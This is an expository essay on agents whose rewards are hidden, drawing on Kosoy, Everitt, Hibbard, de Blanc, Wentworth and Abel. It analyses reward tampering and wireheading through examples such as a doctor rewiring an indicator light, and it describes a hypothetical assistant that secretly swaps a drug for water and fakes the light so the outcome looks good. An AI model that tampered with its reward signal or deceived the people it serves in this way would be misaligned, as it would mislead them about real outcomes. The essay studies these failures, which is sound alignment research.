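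Kosoy measures the effect of this ignorance by Bayesian regret, which is how much more the agent would expect to earn, averaged over the prior, if it knew the true environment from the start. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns an average of 1/2 per step. The informed agent earns 1, so the regret is 1/2 per step however long the agent lives. With a prior of 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy is to keep choosing the favoured action, and the regret is 0.2 per step. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history leaves expected utility unchanged, but it hides this regret because the informed agent's rewards are then calculated as if it didn't know the true environment.

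Kosoy attributes the problem to rewards that depend on a difference nobody could ever observe. She compares this to Alice valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster instead of people in Africa, where the monster's existence and condition don't affect how the world behaves. On this view, Alice's own case is less hopeless than the example of left and right because, although she doesn't perceive the stranger, she could fly to the village and look.

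### Rewards defined by possible experiments

Kosoy solves this by attaching rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do, giving the probability of each observation after every possible sequence of actions and observations from then on. If two states in a model give all the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

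Suppose Alice has two actions, phoning the village and waiting, and two possible observations, the stranger's voice and silence. If she phones, a living stranger answers with probability 0.9 and a dead one never does. If she waits, she hears silence either way. Looking only one step ahead, we can describe each state by two numbers, the probability of a voice if she phones and the probability of a voice if she waits. The state where the stranger is alive is (0.9, 0), and the state where the stranger is dead is (0, 0). These points differ, so the states can have different rewards, even in a year when Alice never phones. If the village had no telephone and Alice had no other way of finding out, both states would be (0, 0) and would have the same reward.

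Kosoy requires an instrumental reward function to be affine, meaning the reward of a mixture of states is the weighted average of their rewards. If a living stranger is worth 10 and a dead one 0, an even chance of either must be worth 5. Kosoy's reason is that the agent cannot distinguish a mixture of instrumental states from a lottery between them, and should value a lottery at its expected reward.

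For example, if the stranger has an even chance of being alive and would answer 90% of calls if alive, Alice has a 0.45 probability of hearing a voice on a single call. The probability is the same if the stranger is certainly alive but answers only 45% of calls. If only the next step counted, both situations would have to be worth 5. But Alice can call twice. In the first situation, an answer to the first call shows that the stranger is alive, so the probability of an answer to the second call rises to 0.9, while in the second situation it stays at 0.45. The two situations are therefore different instrumental states over two steps, and a reward function that looks further ahead can give them different rewards.

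The function must also be continuous. If two states would behave in nearly the same way for a long time, whatever the agent did, they must have nearly the same reward, even if they could diverge in the remote future.

Kosoy's other definition uses experiments. An experiment here is a policy that eventually stops with probability 1 in every environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces. The reward of a state is the average score the experiment would give if the agent began it in that state. In the telephone case, Alice could call once and score $10/0.9 \approx 11.1$ for a voice and 0 for silence. If the stranger is alive, the average score is 0.9 × 11.1 = 10, and if the stranger is dead, it is 0. No single call yields a score of exactly 10, but the estimate is right on average.

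Kosoy proves that the two definitions describe the same reward functions. In one half of the proof, Kosoy shows that every experiment defines a continuous affine function. The average score is affine because mixing two starting states mixes the histories that follow in the same proportions. It is continuous because there is a number of steps by which the experiment has almost certainly stopped in every environment, so anything the environment would do much later hardly affects the average.

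The other half constructs an experiment for any given continuous affine function. Kosoy approximates the function by simpler ones that depend on only a limited number of future steps. She then writes the original function as an approximation plus a series of ever smaller corrections, each of which depends on slightly more steps. A finite experiment can estimate each term. The full experiment picks one term at random, runs the experiment for that term and scales the score so that the overall average equals the function's value.

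The theorem guarantees that an experiment exists, but choosing a good one is harder. If Alice's reward were defined by the single telephone call, she could earn it by installing an answering machine that played the stranger's voice on 90% of calls. The resulting state would be (0.9, 0), the same as for a living stranger. A longer experiment that included a visit would expose the machine. But if no action could expose a forgery, every instrumental reward function would have to assign the forgery the same reward as the real thing.

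Kosoy leaves open how to specify a suitable function. A designer might start with rewards for the states of one model of the world and extend them to all instrumental states. One of her suggestions is to choose the extension with the shortest description, measured by the length of a program that carries out the experiment and computes its score. A single telephone call takes a shorter program than a call followed by a visit, so a preference for short programs might well favour the experiment that Alice could cheat. That would depend on how much the original rewards already ruled out.

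### The box with a shutter

Kosoy illustrates instrumental rewards with Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside that control mechanical arms inside. The arms can bend scrap metal into paperclips, but mice run about in the box wrecking things. Pulling the levers makes sounds that hint at what is happening inside. Clippy can also open a shutter over a window to see the metal, but opening it makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever they have made, and Clippy cannot control the arms while the shutter is open.

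Looking therefore destroys what Clippy values. A glance lets Clippy estimate the reward for the state just before the shutter opened, but it must then start again. Its best strategy is to open the shutter occasionally until it understands the levers, and otherwise keep it closed. It earns nearly all of its reward while it sees no paperclips. If Clippy valued the sight of paperclips, it would have to open the shutter to earn any reward.

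Kosoy also considers "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on the agent's history as well as on the current instrumental state. The agent can still estimate such a reward by experiment, but only if it remembers its whole history, because the reward may depend on what it forgets. She regards purely instrumental rewards as a better model of goal-directed behaviour, since any policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward.

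### What an occasional look is enough to learn

If looking is possible but disruptive, an agent has to divide its time between earning reward and finding out what earns it. Kosoy proves that, under certain conditions, it can do this with little loss. Her proof covers a case simpler than Clippy's, where the agent observes the state at every step but doesn't know what the state means. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees the colour and position of every ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell how well it is doing until it runs an experiment to find the weight of a ball.

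Her algorithm alternates between earning and testing:

1. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis as likely to be drawn as the agent currently believes it to be true.
2. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis during an episode of random length.
3. It runs the experiment that estimates the reward, updates its probabilities and draws again.

The robot might start by assuming that gold is heavier and sort accordingly for a while. It would then weigh a ball and update its beliefs before the next round. If weighing takes 5 steps and an average episode lasts 100, the robot spends about 5% of its time weighing. If the average episode lasted 1,000 steps, this would fall to about 0.5%, but the robot would act longer on each wrong guess.

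Kosoy's result bounds the agent's regret, and the regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient, meaning as its discount factor approaches 1. In that limit, the bound depends on how complicated the set of possible reward functions is, how long the experiment takes on average, and how much the starting state can affect the agent's long-run reward. The complexity of the rest of the environment affects only a lower-order term, though Kosoy warns that this term could still be very large in practice.

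The result requires the experiment to finish within a bounded average time, which Kosoy shows is possible for reward functions in which differences further in the future matter less and less at a steady rate. The environment must also contain no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. Finally, the agent must observe the state, so the bound doesn't apply to Clippy's box, where the metal is out of sight. Kosoy hoped to treat such cases in a later essay. The result at least shows that Alice can learn how to earn a reward that is imperceptible at nearly every step.

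### Paying to see the reward

Kosoy notes that Krueger and colleagues had already studied a simpler arrangement in 2016, which they called active reinforcement learning. Their agent can ask for its reward at any step and gets the answer immediately. It aims to maximize the sum of all its rewards, seen and unseen, minus a fixed penalty for each question. They ran experiments with such agents but derived no regret bound.

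Suppose Alice plans to make ten gifts, each to one of two charities. Exactly one of the charities delivers its nets, and she thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is the first. Each gift to the charity that delivers is worth 10, and both charities send the same letter. If she never asks, her best choice is to give to the first charity every time, with an expected reward of 8 per gift.

Now suppose she can pay an inspector to find out whether her first gift worked. If it did (probability 0.8), she changes nothing. If it did not (probability 0.2), she switches and gains 10 on each of the nine remaining gifts. The inspection is therefore worth 0.2 × 9 × 10 = 18 to her. If it costs more than that, she should keep giving without ever learning whether she chose well.

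After the tenth gift, an inspection has no value because no choices remain for it to improve, although the last stranger's survival still counts for the full 10. An agent that maximizes a hidden reward therefore has no reason to observe it except to guide later actions. Many donors would still like to know what became of the last gift, and to model them we would have to add a reward for knowing.

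In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see its reward by accepting a penalty. Monitored Markov decision processes are more general, because a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor can have its own state, which the agent may be able to influence, again for some penalty. For instance, a supervisor may report results only when she is in the office, and the agent may have to fetch her. The reward counts toward the agent's objective whether or not the monitor reveals it. If the monitor never reveals the rewards that matter and they can't be inferred from anything else, the agent is in the same position as in Kosoy's example of left and right.

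Seeing a reward also doesn't help much if it may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose true reward is hidden and whose observed reward may be distorted by sensory errors or software bugs. Suppose one state has a true reward of 0.8 and shows 0.8, while another has a true reward of 0.1 but shows 1 because of a faulty sensor. An agent that trusts the displayed reward will settle in the second state, and more readings from the same sensor will only confirm its choice. Similarly, if Alice's inspector takes bribes from the charity, hiring the same inspector again won't tell her whether the nets arrived. Everitt and colleagues found that traditional learning methods do badly in such problems, even under strong simplifying assumptions and when they try to compensate for the possible errors.

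### The agent's own death

Instrumental rewards are particularly hard to use for an agent that sacrifices itself for something it values. Kosoy imagines a robot bodyguard whose main goal is to keep one person alive. When assassins shoot at the person, the best policy may be to block the bullets, even though this destroys the robot. The value of the sacrifice depends on whether the person then escapes, but by then the robot can no longer observe anything.

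Kosoy's definitions assume that actions and observations go on forever. The simplest way to include death is to add an observation that the agent always receives after it dies and never before. But then every world in which the robot is dead produces the same observation whatever action is taken, so these worlds form a single instrumental state and must all have the same reward, whether or not the person escaped.

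The robot could instead become a "ghost" that still observes the world but can no longer affect it. A prior that favours short programs might naturally include such hypotheses. If an AI watches a room through a camera, a program that generates the video may contain nothing that makes it stop when the AI shuts down. Worlds in which the person lives and worlds in which the person dies would then be different instrumental states again, and could have different rewards. Kosoy considers this fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour, because the robot would make the sacrifice only if it assigned enough probability to observations it may never have.

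A hidden reward tape can easily represent the bodyguard's goal. After the robot's death, the environment can keep writing a high reward for every step on which the person is alive and a low one otherwise. In Kosoy's terms, many "dead" states produce the same observation but have different rewards. However, no general guarantee of learning is then possible. The robot can only do what is best according to its prior, as Alice did when she gave the stranger a 0.8 chance of survival. Kosoy finds this too weak a requirement, because it guarantees nothing in any particular environment, and also too strong, because the calculation is intractable.

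Death is also a trap, and Kosoy's regret bound excludes traps. She suggests handling them by combining instrumental rewards with her own method, delegative reinforcement learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019) explains that the algorithm sometimes lets an external advisor choose an action, which makes a regret bound possible even in environments with traps. The agent can then avoid the traps that the advisor knows about. In the combined method, rewards after death could be arbitrary, but rewards during life would have to be instrumental, and the experiments that estimate them would have to be safe. Kosoy thought it plausible that such an agent could learn to behave well, but she left the proof for later work.

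She also speculates that people learn in this way, with society as the advisor. A person who dies for loved ones or a greater good would then be following other people's advice about the value of a world they will not see. On this account, such a sacrifice makes sense for an individual but not for humanity as a whole, because nobody outside humanity could advise it. Kosoy finds this compatible with intuition. Some people's intuitions will differ, since a person can hope that wild animals flourish long after the last human has died, and might accept some cost to humanity for that.

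## How a hidden reward differs from a perception-determined utility

An agent that maximizes a hidden reward never learns the total reward it receives. If the rewards are bounded and the agent's prior stays fixed, it still makes the same choices as some agent that maximizes a history-determined utility, which is computed from the agent's own actions and perceptions. This utility usually has to depend on the actions as well as the perceptions, so a perception-determined utility often cannot produce the same choices.

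Consider a doctor whose patient lies in a sealed room. She never sees the patient, but there is a light outside the door. She has three options:

- She can treat the patient, which works with probability 0.8. The light turns green if the treatment works and stays dark if it fails.
- She can rewire the light, which turns it green and leaves the patient ill.
- She can do nothing, in which case the light stays dark and the patient stays ill.

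If her utility is 1 for a green light and 0 for a dark one, rewiring is worth 1 and treating is worth 0.8, so she rewires. If a hidden tape instead gives a reward of 1 for recovery, rewiring is worth 0 and treating is still worth 0.8, so she treats.

Now suppose she is unsure which of these facts the tape rewards. She gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that it rewards the green light and $1-p$ to the hypothesis that it rewards recovery. Treating is still worth 0.8, because a successful treatment produces both. Rewiring is worth $p$, so she rewires if $p$ is greater than 0.8. No observation can change $p$, because both hypotheses predict the same light after every action. Even if she opened the door and examined the patient, she would learn whether the patient had recovered but not whether the tape rewards recovery.

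### Turning the tape into a score for histories

We find the matching utility by replacing the total on the tape with its expected value given the history. Let $w(q)$ be the prior probability of environment $q$, and let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations. Let $R(h,q)$ be the expected total on the tape given environment $q$ and history $h$.

1. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces the history $h$ in environment $q$ is a product, $\pi(h)\,q(h)$. The first factor multiplies together the probabilities with which the policy chooses the actions in $h$. The second does the same for the environment's responses to those actions.
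2. The policy's expected total is therefore
$$V(\pi) = \sum_q w(q) \sum_h \pi(h)\,q(h)\,R(h,q).$$
3. Because the total is bounded, we can sum over the environments first without changing the answer:
$$V(\pi) = \sum_h \pi(h) \sum_q w(q)\,q(h)\,R(h,q).$$
4. Define the score of a history as the average total on the tape, weighted by how probable each environment is once the agent has seen that history:
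$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_q w(q)\,q(h)\,R(h,q)}{\sum_q w(q)\,q(h)}.$$
5. Substituting this gives $V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,u(h)$, where $P(h \mid \pi) = \pi(h)\sum_q w(q)\,q(h)$ is the overall probability of the history under the policy.

The policy does not appear in the definition of $u$, so the same function works for every policy. Each policy has the same expected total under $u$ as under the tape, so the best policy for the tape is also the best for $u$. The argument assumes that the environment responds only to the doctor's actions. If it also responded to her plans, $q(h)$ would depend on the policy and the first step would fail.

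Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the replacement one step at a time, estimating each reward from the history up to that step. This also works for endless lives with discounted rewards. The two versions can score the same history differently. If the patient recovered at step 1 but the light changed only at step 2, Kosoy's version would score every treatment 0.8, while $u$ would score each one 1 or 0 depending on the light, with the same average of 0.8.

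For the doctor, the equivalent utility is:

| History | Score if the tape certainly rewards recovery | Score if it rewards the light with probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Treats, green light | 1 | 1 |
| Treats, dark light | 0 | 0 |
| Rewires, green light | 0 | $p$ |
| Does nothing, dark light | 0 | 0 |

Two of these histories contain the same perception, a green light, but have different scores unless $p$ is 1.

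No utility that depends only on perceptions can make treating the patient strictly her best option. Suppose the utility gives $g$ to a green light and $d$ to a dark one. Rewiring is then worth $g$, doing nothing is worth $d$, and treating is worth $0.8g + 0.2d$. This is a weighted average of the other two values, so it can't exceed both. If doing nothing weren't an option, we could make her treat the patient by setting $d$ higher than $g$, but she would do it in the hope that the light stayed dark.

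Perceptions are enough if they include a reliable record of what the agent did. If a camera recorded the doctor's hands and she always saw the recording, "green after treating" and "green after rewiring" would be different perceptions and could have different scores. This would work only if she couldn't tamper with the camera.

### Regret and changes of mind

The replacement leaves the agent's choices unchanged but hides its regret, as in Kosoy's example of left and right. Suppose $p$ is 0.3, so the doctor treats the patient for an expected reward of 0.8. If she knew what the tape rewarded, she would rewire if it was the light and treat if it was recovery. Her expected reward would then be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, so her Bayesian regret is 0.06. Under $u$, however, rewiring is worth 0.3 whichever hypothesis is true, so even an informed doctor could do no better than 0.8, and the regret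 is zero.

Kosoy points out that the replacement can also make the problem computationally harder. A rule that rewards recovery depends on one fact about each patient, while the score $u$ depends on the probability of that fact given everything the doctor has done and seen. If the drug might come from a bad batch, the score for one patient depends on what happened to the others. With four possible outcomes per patient, twenty patients give about a trillion possible histories. A general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores how we constructed the score may have much more difficulty learning it than learning the original reward.

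The two descriptions also differ when the prior changes. Ordinary learning doesn't separate them, because $u$ already includes every update the doctor would make on seeing the light. But people also think of possibilities their prior left out. Suppose the doctor could send the patient to another hospital, where the chance of recovery is 0.6. She prefers her own treatment, which she rates at 0.8. Then she realizes that heat from the drug pump may be setting off the light, and decides that a green light after treatment indicates recovery only half the time. If the tape rewards recovery, her treatment is now worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so she should send the patient to the other hospital. If she kept her old utility function, she would still score "treats, green light" at 1 and continue treating.

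She could calculate a new $u$ from the new prior, but she would need to know that recovery was what mattered, and the old scores don't separate that goal from her old beliefs. A person whose beliefs change in unforeseen ways is therefore easier to describe with a hidden reward, since the goal can stay fixed while the beliefs change.

### Falsified perceptions

Rewiring the light is an example of tampering with the inputs of a reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from tampering with the function itself, which for the doctor would mean changing the rule so that a dark light also counted as success.

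A doctor whose tape certainly rewards recovery may have a reason to keep the light accurate. Suppose the first dose cures 80% of patients, and a second dose would cure 80% of the rest but kill any patient who had already recovered. With an accurate light, she can give the second dose only when the light stays dark, which raises the chance of recovery to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the light is always green, her best plan is to give one dose and stop, which leaves the chance at 0.8. The accurate light is therefore worth 0.16 to her.

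Like Alice's inspection, an accurate light has no value once no decisions remain for it to inform. The equivalent history-determined utility gives the doctor the same incentives as the tape does, including the incentive to rewire the light when $p > 0.8$.

### Rewards after death

Suppose treating the patient also infects the doctor, who dies before the light can change. If her rewards were visible, death would count as zero reward at every later step, as Martin and colleagues prove, so treating would be worth nothing to her. With a hidden tape, treating is still worth 0.8, for the same reason that the bodyguard's sacrifice could be worthwhile.

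The equivalent utility assigns 0.8 to the history that ends with the treatment, whatever happens to the patient afterwards. Her decision is the same, because she must make it before either outcome occurs.

AIXI's framework leaves open how to score a history that breaks off, as the perilous environment showed. If the environment's program keeps writing rewards on a hidden tape after it stops writing observations, the score is the expected value of the remaining rewards. This score can differ from zero, the score under visible rewards, and from the value of the worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter show that the worst-case method cannot reproduce the most general utilities that treat the missing probability as a chance of death.

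### Unbounded rewards

If rewards have no upper limit, the third step of the derivation can fail. Suppose the doctor has an infinite numbered list of hypotheses about how much recovery is worth. Hypothesis $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and says that the tape gives a reward of $2^n$ for recovery. Each hypothesis adds $2^{-n} \times 2^n = 1$ to the expected reward, so the sum is infinite and "treats, green light" has no finite score.

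De Blanc's divergence theorem applies to utilities of perceptions, but hiding the reward doesn't prevent divergence. It does preserve some information that the history scores lose. Suppose a doctor can either treat the patient or send the patient to the other hospital, where the chance of recovery is 0.6. Both options have infinite expected reward, so the expected totals can't rank them. Yet under hypothesis $n$, treating is better by $0.2 \times 2^n$, which is positive for every $n$. The doctor can therefore conclude that treating is better if she compares the options one hypothesis at a time. She can no longer make that comparison once she has averaged over the hypotheses to score each history.

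### Utility on a learned model

Two other proposals don't use a tape and instead apply the utility to the world, or at least to the agent's model of it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard introduces the idea with his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he believes, based on a mental model built from past observations, that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a motive to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

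Hibbard's agent learns a model $q_0$ of its environment during a training period, then switches to a utility that depends on the model's internal states:
$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z)$$
Here $z$ is a possible history of those states. In the doctor's case, it would include whether the patient recovered. Like our derivation, the formula averages over what the agent can't see and gives a utility on histories. Hibbard emphasizes that the history must include actions, because otherwise the agent could not account for some of its actions blinding it.

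One difference is that Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model, while the agent with a hidden tape averages over all of them. Suppose a cure is worth 1, staying ill 0.9, and death 0. A doctor gives probability 0.6 to a model in which a new drug always cures and 0.4 to one in which it always kills. If she averages over both models, the drug is worth 0.6, which is less than the 0.9 for staying ill, so she should not give it. If she uses only the more probable model, the drug is worth 1 and she gives it.

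Hibbard tests the idea on two small artificial worlds. The first has three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both of its observations with any values, which amounts to having a delusion box. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that at each step, with probability 0.01, one of them takes the opposite value.

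The agent can discover the hidden variable because the two visible ones usually go through a cycle of seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in that cycle without a third. Hibbard wrote a program to search 1,458 candidate rules of the simplest possible form, and only one reproduced the cycle, apart from a version with its two inputs swapped. Under this rule, the hidden variable always takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match the hidden variable every time. An agent that overwrites its observations gradually loses track because it can't see when the variables depart from the cycle, which gives the agent a reason to leave its observations alone.

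In the second world, the utility depends on a variable the agent can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. By watching it, the agent can predict it perfectly on three steps out of four but has to guess on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If the agent permanently overwrites its observations, the average falls to 0.5.

Both worlds contain some randomness, and the result depends on it. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so its utility gives it no reason to prefer accurate ones. He also acknowledges that he has given examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. Still, the examples show how an agent can avoid deluding itself even when nothing forbids it, because its utility depends on facts it must keep track of and delusion makes that harder.

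### Utility on environment programs

Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* keeps AIXI's full range of hypotheses. An environment program $q$ and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, so Mennen defines the utility, $U(q, a_1..a_m)$, on those two things. The agent uses the same formula as for a hidden tape, with $U$ in place of the sum of rewards. A hidden tape is a special case in which $U$ adds up whatever $q$ writes on the tape. Mennen assumes that $U$ is bounded because the sum in the agent's formula might not converge otherwise.

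If the agent lives forever, Mennen also requires $U$ to be continuous in the sequence of actions, for much the same reason as Wyeth and Hutter. If $U$ isn't continuous, the agent can choose a policy at its first step whose expected utility is within a tiny amount of the best attainable level, and follow that policy forever.

Mennen's claim that with this formula "there is no danger of the agent wireheading" is too optimistic. The formula removes the agent's incentive to deceive itself about whatever $U$ measures, but somebody still has to make $U$ measure the patient's health. On Mennen's account, $U$ only has to compute what happens in each program and how desirable it is. Suppose we wrote a $U$ that searched each program for a variable that changes when a treatment succeeds, and counted that variable as the patient's health. The light also changes when a treatment succeeds. If the search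 picked out the variable for the light, the doctor would rewire the light, and she would be maximizing $U$ correctly.

Hibbard's agent has the same difficulty, since its designers must write the utility before the agent has learned its model. They can give only a description, such as a person's name, address and photographs, for the agent to match to something in the model later. In the first of his artificial worlds, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed". This description would be ambiguous if the learned model had two unobserved variables, and would refer to nothing if the model had none. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, but he leaves it to others to work out how to match them to the model.

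### When the model changes

Even a description that works may stop working when the agent finds a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects in a model. De Blanc imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that has no atoms among its basic objects, the old utility function no longer determines how good any state is.

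A perception-determined utility avoids the crisis because the agent's possible perceptions stay the same whatever it comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The doctor's patient would object to a utility that rewards the green light for the same reason.

De Blanc instead looks for a translation between the models. For each state in the new model, it gives probabilities for the states of the old model that it might correspond to. The utility of the new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find a good translation, de Blanc also constructs one in the reverse direction and applies two tests:

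- If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the first model predicts.
- Corresponding states should lead to similar perceptions.

A program starts from random translations and improves them in small steps, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. De Blanc tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then learns it has five. It can see when it is at either end but can't tell the middle places apart. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other place had 0, as most people would expect.

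De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also leaves out the reasons for the original utility. Suppose the doctor's old model has two states, "ill" and "well", and a new model adds "carrier", for people who feel healthy but can infect others. If carriers behave much like well people, the method might match "carrier" to "well" with probability 0.9 and assign it a utility of 0.9. That would be too high if the doctor wanted to stop an epidemic, and perhaps too low if she only wanted her patient to feel better.

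Kosoy avoids translation by defining rewards through the results of possible experiments, which every model must predict. She sees no reason why de Blanc's method should produce a reward function of this kind.

A hidden tape moves the crisis from the utility function to the prior, where observations can't correct a mistake. Every hypothesis comes with its own rewards, so if the doctor switches from a classical model to a quantum one, the quantum program already has a reward tape. But the prior has to contain quantum programs whose tapes reward recovery, and give them much more weight than those whose tapes reward green lights. To set up such a prior, we need to know which patterns in a quantum program amount to a recovered patient.

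### What values point to

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes the same difficulty from the point of view of someone who wants to help another person get what they value. Wentworth argues that human values depend mainly on latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly, such as trees and other people's happiness. We care about the true state of these things rather than our estimates of it. A person can even value the happiness of somebody they have never thought about, because a model can cover a large world without working out every detail.

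The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the real world or in another model corresponds to these variables. Wentworth considers it the main conceptual obstacle to building AI systems that pursue human values. In one of the essay's examples, an AI learns a person's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds with visible mass graves low but does not notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI may conclude that the person prefers killings to stay out of the news.

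The doctor's case shows how this mistake could arise from the equivalence we derived. Suppose an assistant wants to help her and learns the utility $u$, which gives 1 to "treats, green light". The assistant secretly replaces the drug with water and wires the light to turn green whenever she gives it. The doctor gets a score of 1 every time, but no patient recovers. The score $u$ was a good substitute for the hidden reward only on average under the doctor's prior, which assigned zero probability to such an assistant. If the assistant aimed at the reward on the tape instead, it would gain nothing by replacing the drug with water.

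To aim at the tape, though, the assistant must find the doctor's patient in its own model of the world. Wentworth sees a dilemma. If the assistant uses the doctor's model, it inherits her errors, but if it uses a better model, the things she values may not appear in it. The dilemma is less serious for some things people value than for others. Wentworth points out that trees form a repeating pattern that helps predict what one will find elsewhere, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize it. The same is probably true of patients and their recovery.

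It is not true of ghosts, Wentworth's example of something a person might value that doesn't exist. A hidden tape does determine what such a person should do, though the answer may be unwelcome. Suppose the tape gives a reward only for happy ghosts, and the person thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that ghosts exist. In every program without ghosts, the reward is 0 whatever the person does, so those programs don't affect the choice. The person should therefore spend a lifetime trying to please ghosts. If the tape also gave an equal reward for each recovered patient, almost any chance to treat one would take priority over pleasing ghosts.

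## What a hidden reward can represent, and whether it can be inferred

Whether every set of values has a matching reward tape depends on how much of the history each reward can reflect. If the reward at a step depends only on what happens at that step, some simple aims have no matching tape. If it can depend on everything that has happened so far, almost every aim has one, but so does almost every kind of behaviour, including behaviour that serves no aim.

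### Aims without a matching reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's current state, its action and the next state. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. The paper proves that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

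Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Alice's wish to give Ben and Cora one present each has the same form, with the two years as the states. As we saw earlier, the two fair plans together contain the same four yearly rewards as the two unfair ones. If a reward that ignored the past made both fair plans optimal, the unfair plans would tie with them, and Alice would be just as content to give Ben both presents.

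Alice has four plans, so there are 15 possible non-empty sets of acceptable plans. For 9 of these sets, a reward that ignores the past can make exactly the acceptable plans optimal. If the acceptable plans only have to beat the others and needn't tie, the number rises to 13, because the reward can then express aims such as "anything except two presents for Cora". It still can't express the set of the two fair plans or the set of the two unfair ones.

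Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. Fewer sets could be expressed when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Even if the designer can also choose the discount factor, some sets still can't be expressed.

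A hidden reward can also fail to capture values about situations that never arise. Someone may want to be a person who would hide a refugee, even if no refugee ever asks them for help. The policy of hiding refugees and the policy of turning them away then produce the same events, so they earn the same total reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a preference between policies is a preference between the histories those policies produce. People who care about their own character may reject that assumption. A hidden tape can represent their concern only if a person's dispositions count as part of the state of the world.

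### Five axioms and human preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences between probability distributions over histories and identifies five axioms that these preferences must satisfy for a Markov reward to represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that preferences satisfy the first four exactly when they rank options by the expected value of some utility function.

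- **Completeness:** given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
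- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1, whatever the two histories are.

Preferences satisfy all five exactly when some utility function representing them has the form
$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$
where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. Applying this repeatedly turns the utility into a discounted sum of rewards. The theorem also covers a designer who observes more than the agent does, which is close to the case of a hidden reward. We can read the histories as sequences of events in the world, such as the stranger's survival, instead of the agent's own perceptions.

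Human preferences often seem incomplete. Someone with job offers as a judge and as a nurse may have no preference between them, and may still have none after the hospital adds £100 to the nursing salary. If they had been indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them prefer the nursing job. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability.

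Transitivity is easier to accept as an ideal than to follow. Suppose a tenant always takes the larger of two flats when the rents differ by £50 but the cheaper one when they differ by £100. She prefers 45 square metres at £1,050 to 40 at £1,000, and 50 at £1,100 to 45 at £1,050, but she prefers the 40-square-metre flat to the 50-square-metre one. She would probably want to revise one of these preferences if somebody pointed out that they form a cycle.

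Independence conflicts with choices that many people make in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the result of an 89% chance that both options share, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires that this difference not affect which option people prefer.

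Limits on acceptable risk cause the same problem. Suppose a traveller wants to see as many sights as possible while keeping her chance of missing a flight below 10%. A museum visit offers five sights but a 15% chance of missing the flight, so she prefers to wait at the airport. But if she first tosses a coin and must wait at the airport on tails, planning to visit the museum on heads carries only a 7.5% chance of missing the flight. She now prefers the museum for heads, which reverses her earlier preference. Bowling and colleagues construct similar cases that violate independence and continuity.

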